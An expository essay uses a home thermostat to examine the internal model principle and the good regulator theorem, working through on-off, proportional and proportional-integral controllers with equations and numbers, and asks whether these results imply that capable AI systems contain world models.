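# Does a feedback controller contain a model of its environment?

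## The thermostat question and the parts of a feedback loop

A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a desired value, and acts to shrink the difference. Thermostats and cruise controls work this way. In the 1970s control theorists proved the first of a family of theorems called the internal model principle. According to this principle, a controller that does this job perfectly, and keeps doing it when conditions change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that keeps disturbing it. An older and looser theorem comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. People usually quote it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Researchers in artificial intelligence now cite both results as reasons to expect capable AI systems to contain models of the world. A thermostat is about the simplest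 device on which to check that reasoning.

Suppose a thermostat holds a living room at 20 °C while the temperature outside falls from 5 °C on Monday to −10 °C on Thursday. The thermostat has an indoor thermometer and a wire to the heater, but no forecast or outdoor sensor. The heater still supplies roughly the right amount of extra heat on Thursday. Must the thermostat contain a model of the weather to do this?

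### The parts of the loop

The room and its heater are the plant, the engineering term for the system being controlled. The thermostat is the controller, which reads a signal and sets the plant's input, here the heater's power. The setpoint is the target value, 20 °C. The error is the setpoint minus the measured temperature, so a room at 18 °C has an error of +2 degrees. A disturbance is anything from outside the loop that changes the temperature, such as cold air, sun through the window or guests' body heat.

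A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. For the simplified room below, the state is only the indoor temperature. A controller's state is whatever it stores from one moment to the next, and some controllers store nothing.

The least familiar part is the exosystem, the process outside the loop that generates the disturbances and the target values. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, calls it the "outside world". The loop does not affect the exosystem; the weather changes the room's temperature, for example, but the heater does not change the weather. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses the example of a home thermostat, where the exosystem includes the outdoor temperature, the sun, the people in the house and a clock-driven schedule of target temperatures (setpoints).

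An exosystem is a rule for how signals change. If the outdoor temperature stays constant all week, the rule is "no change", whether the temperature is 5 °C or −10 °C. A swing between day and night needs a different rule, an oscillation with a period of 24 hours. Real weather is less regular than either. Wonham called the environment in these theorems a "convenient fiction", a phrase that *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes up. This environment is a placeholder for the disturbances that the designer wants the controller to cope with. The theorems therefore bear on whether a thermostat models a rule that an engineer has chosen to represent the weather, which is a narrower question than whether it models the weather.

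Feedback closes the loop. The heater warms the room, the thermometer reading rises, the error shrinks, and the controller cuts the power. Nothing in this circuit senses the cold air outside. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, used a cow to compare responding to a drop in temperature with responding to its cause. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin sense icy air directly, so the animal warms up before its blood temperature drops. Conant and Ashby called the first arrangement error-controlled and thought it primitive. The living-room thermostat has only that arrangement, so the weather affects it only through the temperature of the room.

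### The room in numbers

One equation describes the room well enough for everything that follows:

C dT/dt = u − k(T − T_out)

Here T is the indoor temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and u is the heater's power in watts. The left side is the rate at which the room stores heat. The right side is the heater's power minus the rate at which heat leaks out, which is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The constant C is the room's heat capacity, 5,000,000 joules per degree. The constant k is the leakage, 100 watts per degree of difference. The equation leaves out many things, including sunshine, heat from guests, and the delay before a radiator gets hot.

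With 20 °C inside and 5 °C outside, the gap is 15 degrees and the room loses 1,500 watts. A heater running at 1,500 watts balances the loss. If the heater is switched off, the room cools by 0.0003 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in the first hour. The room drifts towards the outdoor temperature on a time scale of C divided by k, which is 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours.

The equation also explains why anyone would suspect a thermostat of harbouring a model. To hold the room at 20 °C, the left side has to be zero, and then

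u = k(20 − T_out)

The heater must supply 1,500 watts when it is 5 °C outside, 2,000 watts at 0 °C and 3,000 watts at −10 °C. A controller that holds the setpoint therefore settles on a power that depends on the outdoor temperature, which it never measures. Adding an outdoor sensor and a built-in table of the watts needed at each temperature would not be enough. If somebody leaves the door to a cold hallway ajar and k rises from 100 to 120, the room needs 1,800 watts when it is 5 °C outside, but the table still gives 1,500.

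### Three thermostats

Three designs will serve as test cases. All of them see the same error signal, which I is absent from no design's input.

 That sentence came out garbled. It should read: all of them receive the same error signal and nothing else.

The on-off thermostat switches the heater to full power when the room falls to 19.5 °C and switches it off when the room reaches 20.5 °C. Between those temperatures it leaves the heater as it was. This gap, called the switching band, prevents the relay from clicking on and off continually around 20 °C. Because the heater can be either on or off at 20 °C, the thermostat has to store one bit recording the heater's present setting. Most household thermostats work this way.

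The proportional thermostat sets the power in proportion to the error, u = K·e, where e is the error and K is a fixed number called the gain. With a gain of 500 watts per degree, a room one degree too cold gets 500 watts and a room two degrees too cold gets 1,000. The thermostat stores nothing, so the power at any moment depends only on the error at that moment.

The proportional-integral thermostat adds a second term, giving u = K·e + K_i·∫e dt. The integral is the running total of all past error. It rises while the room is too cold, falls while the room is too warm, and stays constant when the error is zero. An integrator stores this total, which is the controller's entire state. Most control loops in factories and refineries use this scheme or a close variant.

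### From a hypothesis to an argument

The idea that a successful regulator needs a model is older than the theorems. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations of several frequencies to give the height of the tide. Craik hypothesized that brains do something comparable, and that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out actions before taking them. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed a proof that would move model-making "from optional to compulsory", at least for regulators that are both simple and successful. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham then proved a precise result for linear systems in papers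 published in 1975 and 1976, including *The internal model principle of control theory*.

Put together and applied to the living room, these claims yield a short argument:

1. Whatever robustly rejects a disturbance must contain a model of the disturbance's source.
2. A thermostat robustly rejects the disturbances that the weather causes.
3. So a thermostat contains a model of the weather.

The conclusion follows if every word keeps the same meaning throughout the argument, but the words may well not. In the LessWrong explainer *The internal model principle*, Harwood calls the usual statement of the principle "one of those sentences where every word needs a footnote".

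In the linear theorem, "robustly rejects" means that the error goes to exactly zero, and still does so after small changes in the plant, such as a door left ajar. Households are less strict. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that counts as good if it keeps the temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C, a standard that many crude devices meet. Anyone who applies the strict standard in the first premise and the household standard in the second uses the term in two senses. Whether the second premise is true depends on the particular thermostat.

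Baltieri and colleagues ask whether cognitive scientists and control theorists mean the same mathematical objects by "internal model", and give only a partial answer.

### Two conclusions about AI

Some writers accept the argument and extend it to more complex systems, reasoning that if even a thermostat needs a model of what it resists, a system that handles thousands of tasks in changing surroundings must need one all the more. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the modern idea of a world model to Conant and Ashby and to Francis and Wonham, and describes their results as very close to the intuition that good control requires an internal predictive model. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) argues similarly and includes a thermostat among its examples. Newer work seeks theorems about agents directly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under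 Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives conditions under which a capable agent already holds enough information for someone to compute a model of its environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) names the good regulator theorem as the classical statement behind such work.

The argument from thermostats to AI has a gap. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives as its core definition of a world model one that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. An exosystem, such as the weather, is by definition unaffected by the controller's actions. A perfect copy of it would therefore predict the weather but contain no information about what happens when the heater comes on.

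Others reply that a box storing a single number plainly has no model worth the name, so if the theorems imply that it has one, "containing a model" is too weak a condition to mean anything. The engineer had to know that heaters warm rooms and had to wire the relay the right way round, but the relay needs only the wiring. Some current definitions are easy to satisfy. For Ruffini, a regulator contains a model of the world whenever knowing the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the world, and he says a simple on-off thermostat qualifies. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that one can view even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a model. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a model in their sense, and accept that the model may be trivial.

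A low bar in one definition does not make every definition cheap, though. A clock in an empty house keeps step with the sun, and nothing in the house uses it to plan the day. Whether it "models" the sun depends on whether keeping step is enough. Five senses of the word need keeping apart:

- A generator copy is a part of the controller that, with zero input, reproduces the exosystem's dynamics.
- A structural match is a mapping between two systems' states that holds as both change over time.
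- An attributed belief is one that an observer can consistently assign to the controller's states as its inputs arrive.
- A recoverable predictor is a forecast of the environment's responses that an outsider can compute from the agent's behaviour.
- A used representation is an internal stand-in for the environment that the system draws on in choosing what to do.

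## The internal model principle for linear systems

Control theorists use "internal model" to mean a generator copy, and they can prove that certain controllers need one. Francis, Sebakhy and Wonham (1974) used the phrase "the internal model principle" in the subtitle of *Synthesis of multivariable regulators*, a year before the result that now carries the name. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) considered regulators that keep the loop stable and the error at zero despite small changes in the system's parameters. They proved that any such regulator must feed back the regulated variable and must contain, inside the feedback loop, a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics of the reference and disturbance signals.

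The control engineer Edward Davison worked out the converse in the same years (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*). If a designer puts such a copy in the loop, drives it with the error and stabilizes the whole system, the error goes to zero.

### What the theorem assumes

In a linear system every rate of change is a weighted sum of the current states and inputs. The setting takes four lines:

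dw/dt = Sw (the exosystem)

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Nw (the plant)

e = Hx + Fw (the error)

dz/dt = G₁z + G₂e, with u = Lz + Ke (the controller)

The states of the exosystem, the plant and the controller are w, x and z, and each may be a list of numbers. The capital letters are tables of fixed weights. For the living room, w holds the setpoint and the outdoor temperature, x is the indoor temperature and u is the heater's power. If the setpoint and the outdoor temperature stay constant, S is a table of zeros. The proportional-integral thermostat fits the last line with z as the running total of the error, G₁ = 0, G₂ = 1 and L = K_i. Half a century later, *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024) still sets up the plant and exosystem in nearly this form.

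The theorem assumes that the exosystem's signals do not die out. Constants, ramps and endless oscillations all qualify. A burst of warmth from a cooling oven does not, because it fades, and a stable loop recovers from it without an internal model. The theorem also requires the loop to be stable, meaning that when the exosystem produces no signal, the room and the controller both settle down from any starting point.

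Regulation must also be robust, which here means that it persists under small changes to the weights in the plant and error equations. The exosystem's S must stay fixed, a restriction that *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) traces back to the 1970s definition. A daily swing in outdoor temperature can therefore grow larger or peak later, because those changes only alter the exosystem's starting state, but its period cannot change from 24 hours to 25.

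Under these premises, the controller must receive the error or measurements from which it can always compute the error. A thermometer in the hallway is not enough to regulate the living room's temperature, because the relation between the two temperatures changes when the door opens or closes. The controller's dynamics, the table G₁, must also contain a copy of the persistent dynamics of S for each regulated output.

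The converse also requires a condition called non-resonance, meaning that the plant must pass signals at every exosystem frequency from its input to the error. If a heater has no effect at one of those frequencies, no controller can use it to cancel a disturbance at that frequency.

### Why zero error forces the controller to generate the signal

Suppose a thermostat is holding a room at exactly 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, which takes 1,500 watts of heating. The thermostat's only input is the error, which is zero, so its current input doesn't distinguish a cold day from a mild one.

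The controller must therefore keep the heater at 1,500 watts without any error input. When e = 0, its equations reduce to dz/dt = G₁z and u = Lz. A proportional thermostat has no internal state z, so at zero error it turns the heater off and the room starts to cool. An integrator stores the accumulated error as z, which can keep the heater at 1,500 watts indefinitely.

The controller must do the same for every signal the exosystem can produce. If the outdoor temperature oscillates with a 24-hour period, so does the required power. An integrator cannot supply this power because its output is constant when the error is zero. The controller needs a part that can oscillate with a 24-hour period with zero input, at any amplitude and phase.

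A heater wired to emit 1,500 watts forever also produces a constant with no input. It has the right dynamics, "no change", in a limited sense, but no error can alter the amount of heat. In the regulator that Bin, Astolfi and Marconi describe, the copy must be controllable from the error, meaning that a suitable history of errors can bring it to any of its states. This excludes the heater. In the thermostat, the integrator's total builds up while the room is too cold, and the integrator holds that total once the error is gone.

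So far the argument has assumed a controller driven only by the error and has barely used robustness. Wonham separates the roles of error feedback and robustness. Error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model even without robustness, provided the exosystem's state is reflected in the controller's state. Requiring robustness makes error feedback necessary. It also closes a loophole that is easier to see in the algebra.

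### The same argument in transfer functions

The Laplace transform turns a signal that varies in time into a function of a complex number s, and differential equations into algebraic ones. A component's transfer function is the ratio of its transformed output to its transformed input. A function's poles are the values of s at which it becomes infinite, and each pole corresponds to one kind of behaviour in time. A pole with a negative real part corresponds to decay, a pole at zero to a constant, and a pair of poles at ±iω to a steady oscillation of frequency ω. An integrator's transfer function is 1/s.

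From here on P is the plant's transfer function and C the controller's; the room's heat capacity, formerly C, becomes C_h. Measured from the setpoint, the room is P = 1/(C_h s + k). The disturbance D enters at the plant's input, because cold air at 5 °C acts on the room like a second heater running at minus 1,500 watts. The controller contributes CE, where E is the transformed error. The temperature's deviation from the setpoint is then P(CE + D), and the error is minus that:

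E = −P(CE + D), and so E = −PD/(1 + PC)

To see when the persistent part of E vanishes, write each transfer function as a ratio of polynomials, P = p₁/p₂ and C = c₁/c₂. Then

E = −[p₁c₂ / (p₂c₂ + p₁c₁)] · D

Stability means that every root of the denominator p₂c₂ + p₁c₁ has a negative real part, so the loop itself adds only terms that decay to zero. Any part of the error that persists must come from the persistent poles of D. The error goes to zero only if the numerator p₁c₂ cancels those poles. At each pole, either c₂ is zero, so the controller also has a pole there, or p₁ is zero, so the plant happens to block that frequency.

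The controller doesn't need a model of the disturbance if the plant itself blocks it. For example, if a machine carries an undamped weight on a spring, and the weight's natural frequency exactly matches the frequency of the shaking force, the weight moves and the machine stands still, even with no controller. But a slight change in the spring moves the zero of p₁, and the cancellation fails. For regulation to survive changes in P, the cancelling factor must be in c₂, so each persistent pole of D needs a matching pole of C. In the room example, the numerator of P is a constant, so it can't cancel a pole of D.

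Chen (2015), in *Internal Model Principle and Repetitive Control*, works the constant case with a plant 1/(ms + b). This is the room with different letters: m for the heat capacity and b for the leakage. The disturbance is d₀/s, and the controller is k_p + k_i/s + k_d s, with a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. Substitution gives

E = −d₀ / [(m + k_d)s² + (k_p + b)s + k_i]

The integrator puts a factor of s in the numerator, which cancels the 1/s of the disturbance. With positive coefficients, both remaining poles have negative real parts, so the error goes to zero. Leaving the door ajar raises b, which changes how the error decays, but it still goes to zero. Setting k_d to zero gives the proportional-integral thermostat.

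Other persistent signals need other components:

| Persistent signal | Equation it obeys | Poles | What the controller must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | dw/dt = 0 | one at 0 | an integrator |
| Ramp (steady rise or fall) | d²w/dt² = 0 | two at 0 | a double integrator |
| Sinusoid of frequency ω | d²w/dt² = −ω²w | ±iω | an oscillator of frequency ω |

If a signal combines several of these, the controller needs the matching part for each. Outdoor temperature has an average level and a daily swing, and the swing is rarely a clean sine wave, so it also has components at 12 hours, 8 hours and so on. For a constant level plus d such components, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi count 2d + 1 states, or stored numbers, per regulated error, so three components would take seven. A repeating signal of arbitrary shape has infinitely many components, and repetitive control handles it with a delay line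 that stores a whole period.

Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, gives a compact test for whether a controller passes. He calls a stabilizing controller robust if it regulates every plant that it stabilizes, which asks for far more than tolerance of small changes. For one input and one output, such a controller works if and only if the transfer function θ of the signal generator can take the form

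θ = α + βC

where α and β are stable, meaning that they contribute nothing persistent of their own. Everything persistent in the signal must come from the controller. For constants θ is 1/s, and the proportional-integral thermostat passes, because

1/s = −K/K_i + (1/K_i)(K + K_i/s)

The proportional thermostat fails because no stable α and β combined with a plain number K can produce a pole at zero. Laakkonen's proof of necessity uses only reference signals, so changing setpoints alone require the model, even if the weather never disturbs the house. He adds that the condition may be too strong when there are disturbances but no reference signals. The proportional thermostat still fails in that case, because the room passes constant disturbances through to the error.

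### One copy for each regulated output

An example with two rooms shows what "suitably reduplicated" means. Suppose the rooms share constant weather, each leaks 100 watts per degree, and a single controller regulates both temperatures. At 5 °C outside, each room needs 1,500 watts. One integrator could in principle drive both heaters, since the rooms always need equal power. If someone then leaves the second room's door ajar, the rooms need 1,500 and 1,800 watts, and one integrator driving both heaters in a fixed ratio cannot supply both. The controller needs two integrators, although there is still only one outdoor temperature.

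For p regulated outputs, the general condition is called a p-copy internal model. *Robust Controllers for Regular Linear Systems with Infinite-Dimensional Exosystems* (2016) defines this to mean that the controller's unforced dynamics have at least p independent modes at each exosystem frequency. *Controller Design for Robust Output Regulation of Regular Linear Systems* (2015) proves that, when p is finite, a stabilizing controller achieves robust regulation if and only if it contains a p-copy internal model. Infinitely many outputs require infinitely many copies. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) points out, for a wave equation, that a robust controller must be infinite-dimensional if the regulated output is a whole profile along the vibrating medium.

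The internal model can also have fewer parts than there are things in the outside world. The exosystem for one room might include a setpoint, an outdoor temperature, steady sunshine and the body heat of four guests. As long as each stays constant, one integrator handles them all, and its value does not distinguish the effect of the guests from that of the cold. The controller has to copy each kind of persistent motion once for every error it must hold at zero. Counting the things in the surroundings can therefore overestimate or underestimate the number of parts in the internal model.

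### Doing without a premise

A controller can do without an internal model when the task is easier than the theorem assumes. The most common relaxation is to accept a small error. A purely proportional controller with gain K, on the plant 1/(ms + b), leaves a constant error of size d₀/(b + K). Once K is large compared with b, doubling the gain roughly halves the error, but no finite gain brings it to zero. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi call regulation "approximate" when the error stays within some bound, and "practical" when the designer can make that bound as small as desired by tuning the controller.

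High gain amplifies the thermometer's noise, may require more power than the heater has, and can cause oscillation in a loop with delays. According to Wonham, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories had established by the 1930s that error feedback alone makes the error small only if the gain is high, while adding an internal model brings the error to exactly zero at moderate average gain. An internal model also relies on high gain but concentrates it at the disturbance's frequency, since a pole of C at iω makes the gain infinite only at ω.

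If nothing ever changes, even feedback is unnecessary. In a house where the door never moves and the outdoor temperature is always 5 °C, a heater fixed at 1,500 watts brings the room to 20 °C without a thermometer. In their review, Bin and colleagues mention an even more trivial case, in which a system's output stays at the target whatever the input. This system regulates perfectly without containing a generator of any signal. A theorem therefore needs some condition, such as robustness, that excludes examples like these.

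This robustness covers changes in the plant, such as a change in the walls of the house, but not changes in the controller. If the integrator leaks slightly, so that its total drains away when the error is zero, its pole lies a little to the left of zero and its gain for constant signals is large but finite. Regulation is then no longer exact, and the room settles at a small error, just enough to replace what leaks. A physical device with an imperfect integrator therefore satisfies the principle only approximately.

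A controller with a sensor on the disturbance can use feedforward. The outdoor thermometer with a built-in table of watts, which failed when the hallway door opened, is an example. It needs no integrator or memory, because the sensor keeps supplying the information that an integrator would otherwise have to store, but it needs the number k, which is a property of the house. The lecture notes *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle* treat the extreme case, in which the controller measures the complete state of the plant and of the exosystem. The input is then a fixed weighted sum of the two states, and the designer finds the weights by solving equations that contain the plant's matrices. Feedforward thus replaces a copy of the signal generator with knowledge of the plant, and loses robustness as a result. Designers often combine the methods, so that feedforward supplies most of the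 power and an integrator supplies the rest.

### A model of the signal, with no model of the plant

The theorem requires the controller to contain the poles of D, but not the dynamics of the plant P. An integrator that handles constant cold in a living room would handle a constant headwind equally well in a car's cruise control, although rooms and cars have little in common.

The gains K and K_i do depend partly on the plant. Davison's regulator has a second part, the stabilizer, which keeps the combination of plant and internal model stable. An unsuitable stabilizer can make the loop oscillate or diverge, and one with the wrong sign would heat a room that is already too warm. But many pairs of gains stabilize the same room, and the same pair stabilizes many rooms, so the gains are not a copy of any one room.

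The designer needs equally little information about the particular signal. The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Internal-model-based Control Theory* contrasts this approach with methods that require the complete past, present and future of the trajectory to be tracked. To design an internal-model controller, the designer needs to know only the signal's class. For the thermostat, the designer needs to know only that the outdoor temperature is constant, not its value.

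Other designs do embed a plant model, and their names can cause confusion. The Smith predictor, which Otto Smith proposed in the 1950s, is meant for plants with a long delay, such as a radiator that takes ten minutes to get hot. The controller simulates the plant without the delay and acts on the simulated temperature. It then corrects the result using the difference between the real measurement and a delayed simulation. "Internal model control", a design method from process engineering, runs a plant model alongside the real plant and gives both the same input. Zafiriou (1987) first designs such a controller as if the model were perfect, then adds a filter to handle mismatch between model and plant. In both schemes the embedded model takes the control input and predicts the plant's response, whereas the generator copy in the Francis–Wonham theorem does not take the control input.

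Neuroscientists use the same phrase for both kinds of model. Bin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people balanced a virtual inverted pendulum by hand and kept it upright through half-second periods when they could not see it. The result suggests that the nervous system uses a copy of the motor command to predict the pendulum's motion. They place such forward models outside the internal model principle because copies of the control signal drive them. In another experiment, people tracked a target by hand along a sinusoidal path, at up to two cycles a second, with no delay. The target moved independently of the hand, so a model of its motion is the kind the principle concerns.

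World models, as AI researchers define them, take actions as inputs. They resemble Smith's simulation, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one inside a controller.

### Nonlinear plants and unknown frequencies

This argument assumes that the plant is linear. In a linear plant, a disturbance that oscillates once a day requires a cancelling input that oscillates once a day, so a copy of the exosystem's dynamics is enough. A nonlinear plant can require an input with other frequencies as well. For example, an object that loses heat only by radiation does so at a rate that depends on the fourth power of the absolute temperature of its surroundings. If that temperature varies sinusoidally over 24 hours, its fourth power contains a constant and components with periods of 24, 12, 8 and 6 hours. The controller must generate all of these to hold the object's temperature exactly constant, though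 the exosystem oscillates only once a day.

The nonlinear theory therefore begins with the required input. Bin and colleagues recount that Alberto Isidori and Christopher Byrnes wrote down the "regulator equations" in 1990. For each exosystem state w, a solution of these equations gives the plant state and the input u(w) that keep the error at zero. The controller must reproduce the signal u(w(t)) when the error is zero. It therefore copies a generator of the input the plant needs, which depends on both the plant and the outside world. If u(w) is a polynomial, as for the radiating object, a larger linear model with the extra frequencies is enough.

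The more general the design, the less its internal model resembles a copy of the exosystem. Lorenzo Marconi, Laurent Praly and Isidori proved in 2007 that almost any sufficiently fast stable linear filter with at least 2n + 2 states, where n is the number of exosystem states, can serve as the internal model if its output is a suitable function of its state. They proved that this function exists but gave no formula for it, so later designers approximate it or fit it to data while the system runs.

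Exact and robust regulation of nonlinear plants runs into a limit that Bin, Astolfi and Marconi prove with a very small example. The exosystem is an oscillator of known frequency with state w = (w₁, w₂), and the plant is

dx/dt = w₁ + u + q(w), with e = x

Without q, a single oscillator in the controller is enough. Now suppose q can be any continuous function below some tiny bound. Along the exosystem's path, q(w) can then contain a constant and N harmonics of the basic frequency, with 2N + 1 freely chosen coefficients, for any N. A smooth controller with a finite number of states can generate only a limited family of signals. For large enough N, some perturbation lies outside that family, however small the bound. So no smooth, finite-dimensional controller brings the error to exactly zero for every such q. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal for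 uncertain nonlinear plants. Their result does not cover infinite-dimensional controllers or discontinuous ones, such as the on-off thermostat.

The principle carries over to nonlinear systems best when the signals are constant, because a constant passed through any fixed function is still a constant. Francis and Wonham had already extended it to constant signals in weakly nonlinear systems in *The internal model principle of control theory*. An integrator still brings the error to zero after small nonlinear changes in the plant, as long as the constant signals are small and the loop stays stable around its resting point. If a nonlinear loop containing an oscillator settles into a periodic motion of the right period, the oscillator removes its own frequency from the error but may leave others.

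Even when the plant is linear, an oscillator tuned to 24 hours leaves some error if the disturbance repeats every 25, because the oscillator's pole does not match the pole of D. Control theorists treat the problem of an exosystem with unknown frequency separately, as adaptive regulation. One design, which Vladimir Nikiforov proposed in 1998, uses a stable filter whose dynamics do not depend on the unknown frequency. The weights that turn the filter's states into an output do depend on it, so the controller adjusts them as it runs. For linear plants, such adaptive designs can again bring the error to exactly zero. For nonlinear plants, according to Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, the distinction between adaptive and robust regulation disappears, because the plant and the exosystem jointly determine the signal that the controller has to produce.

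## Three thermostats tested against the principle

The linear theorem applies only to controllers that bring the error to exactly zero, and still do so after small changes in the plant. We can check which of the three thermostats do this by placing each in the same living room, with a setpoint of 20 °C, a leakage k of 100 watts per degree and a steady outside temperature T_out of 0 °C. The heat load, which is the power needed to hold the room at 20 °C, is then k(20 − T_out) = 2,000 watts.

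Two changes serve as tests. In the first, the outdoor temperature drops to −10 °C. In the second, it stays at 0 °C but somebody opens a window, which raises k from 100 to 150. Either change raises the heat load to 3,000 watts (100 × 30 in the first test, 150 × 20 in the second).

### The on-off thermostat

Give the on-off thermostat a 5,000-watt heater and a switching band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. The course notes *Relay Control* give 0.5 to 1 °F on either side of the setpoint as typical for homes, so this band is at the wide end of normal. With the heater on, the room drifts towards 50 °C, the temperature at which it would lose 5,000 watts. It climbs from the lower edge of the band to the upper in

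50,000 × ln(30.5/29.5) ≈ 1,670 seconds

With the heater off it drifts towards 0 °C, and falls back to the lower edge in

50,000 × ln(20.5/19.5) ≈ 2,500 seconds

The error therefore swings between +0.5 and −0.5 degrees for as long as the cold lasts. Ruffini describes the same bounded cycle and attributes the lack of exact regulation to the missing integrator. According to the theorem, perfect regulation implies an internal model. The switch doesn't regulate perfectly, so the theorem doesn't establish whether it contains one.

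Widening the target does not make the principle apply to the on-off thermostat. Baltieri and colleagues state the regulation condition for any set of target states, which the system must eventually enter and then never leave. The thermostat meets that condition if the target is anything from 19 to 21 °C. But Wonham's set-based version also requires error feedback, meaning that nothing outside the controller drives it while the system is on target. The thermostat fails this requirement because the thermometer reading flips its switch at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, well inside the target. Wonham mentions bang-bang control, which switches between full on and full off, as a setting for which somebody might still work out a version of the principle.

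The switch inside the device stores one bit, which keeps its value while the room temperature is within the band. This makes the switch a generator of constants, but the only constants it can hold are 0 watts and 5,000 watts. Each matches the heating load at one outdoor temperature. When it is 20 °C outside the room needs no heat, and at −30 °C it needs exactly 5,000 watts and would settle at 20 °C with the heater permanently on. At every outdoor temperature in between, neither setting matches the load.

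The heater does supply the right amount of heat on average. It runs 40% of the time, and 40% of 5,000 watts is 2,000 watts. At −10 °C outside, it is on for 2,500 seconds and off for 1,670, so it runs 60% of the time and averages 3,000 watts. This fraction, the duty cycle, follows the heat load so closely that the thermostat might seem to have calculated it.

The thermostat does not store the duty cycle. Its bit records only which edge of the band the room touched last. To get the 40% figure, an observer has to time the on and off periods over at least one full cycle. The lengths of those periods depend on how fast the room warms and cools, so the duty cycle is a property of the trajectory that the room and the switch follow together. If somebody flips the bit by hand in mid-cycle, the regular pattern resumes as soon as the temperature reaches an edge of the band, and the duty cycle returns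 to 40% without the switch relearning anything.

### The proportional thermostat

With a gain of 400 watts per degree, the room stops changing when the heater's power equals the heat loss:

400(20 − T) = 100T, and so T = 16 °C

At 16 °C, the error is 4 degrees and the heater supplies 1,600 watts, which equals the room's heat loss. The thermostat doesn't regulate perfectly, so it doesn't meet the principle's premise. It also has no internal model, because it stores nothing.

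Without heating, the room would sink to 0 °C, 20 degrees below the setpoint. Feedback divides that error by one plus the loop gain, K/k. The thermostat's loop gain is 4, so it cuts the error to a fifth. In a worked example from the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a cruise control has a loop gain of 100, so a slope that would slow the car by 5 miles an hour without feedback slows it by about 0.05. The thermostat would need 10,000 watts per degree to match that loop gain, which would leave an error of 0.2 degrees. But a 5,000-watt heater would then reach full power at an error of only half a degree, so the thermostat would act almost like an on-off switch.

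Many proportional controllers also add a constant, called the bias, so that u = K·e + u_b. The textbook chapter *PID Control* says engineers often fix it at the middle of the actuator's range. Here that is 2,500 watts, which is the right amount only when it is −5 °C outside. When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 21 °C. Somebody could lower the bias to 2,000 watts by hand and get exactly 20 °C. But if the outdoor temperature then dropped to −10 °C, the room would settle at 18 °C, and if it stayed at 0 °C but the window was opened, the room would settle at 18.2 °C. Whoever sets the bias supplies the information about the heat load, and has to supply it again each time the load changes.

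The plain proportional thermostat would reach its setpoint in a perfectly insulated room. The lecture slides *Integral action* point out that some plants have integration built in, and this room is one of them because it accumulates whatever heat it receives. With k = 0 and no other gains or losses, the heater would keep adding heat until the error was zero, and the room would then stay at 20 °C. This is not a way around the theorem, because the result is not robust. If the walls leak even 1 watt per degree, an error of 0.05 degrees returns.

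### The proportional-integral thermostat

The next thermostat keeps the gain of 400 watts per degree and adds an integral term, with K_i = 0.05 watts per degree-second. *PID Control* describes integral action as a way to reset the bias automatically, and an early name for it was "automatic reset".

Suppose the room starts at 16 °C, where the proportional thermostat left it. The error of 4 degrees initially adds 0.2 watts to the integral term every second, or 720 watts an hour. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and the integral term stops changing only when the error is zero. The proportional term then contributes nothing, and the integral term supplies all 2,000 watts. The stored total is 2,000/0.05 = 40,000 degree-seconds, the same as if the room had been one degree too cold for about 11 hours.

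For the theorem to apply, the loop must also be stable. Its poles are the roots of

5,000,000s² + 500s + 0.05 = 0

which are −0.00005 ± 0.000087i. Deviations therefore die away on a time scale of 20,000 seconds, or five and a half hours. Positive coefficients keep the loop stable, and the three here, C_h, k + K and K_i, stay positive whatever the room's heat capacity and leakage. So regulation survives large changes in the walls as well as small ones, provided the heater can supply the power. A real room has delays that this equation leaves out, and a designer has to keep the gains low enough to allow for them.

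When the outdoor temperature drops to −10 °C, the room cools by 1.1 degrees over the first three and a half hours. It recovers, overshoots by about 0.2 degrees roughly ten hours later, and returns to 20 °C with the integral term at 3,000 watts. Of the three devices, only this one meets the theorem's premises, and it meets them for constant signals. It also contains an integrator, which the linear theory proves any such controller needs.

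The tampering test gives a different result here because the integrator stores something that the loop uses. If somebody resets the integral to zero while the room is at 20 °C and it is 0 °C outside, the heater cuts out and the room cools by 2.2 degrees before the thermostat has rebuilt enough of the integral to start warming it again.

The table shows how the three devices settle.

| | 0 °C outside | −10 °C outside | 0 °C outside, window open |
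|---|---|---|---|
| Heat load at 20 °C | 2,000 W | 3,000 W | 3,000 W |
| On-off: share of time on | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Proportional: room temperature | 16.0 °C | 14.0 °C | 14.5 °C |
| Proportional-integral: room temperature | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C |
| Proportional-integral: integral term | 2,000 W | 3,000 W | 3,000 W |

### What the integrator's state tracks

Once the room's temperature has settled, the integrator's running total depends on present conditions and no longer on the details of past errors, so one can ask which of those conditions it represents.

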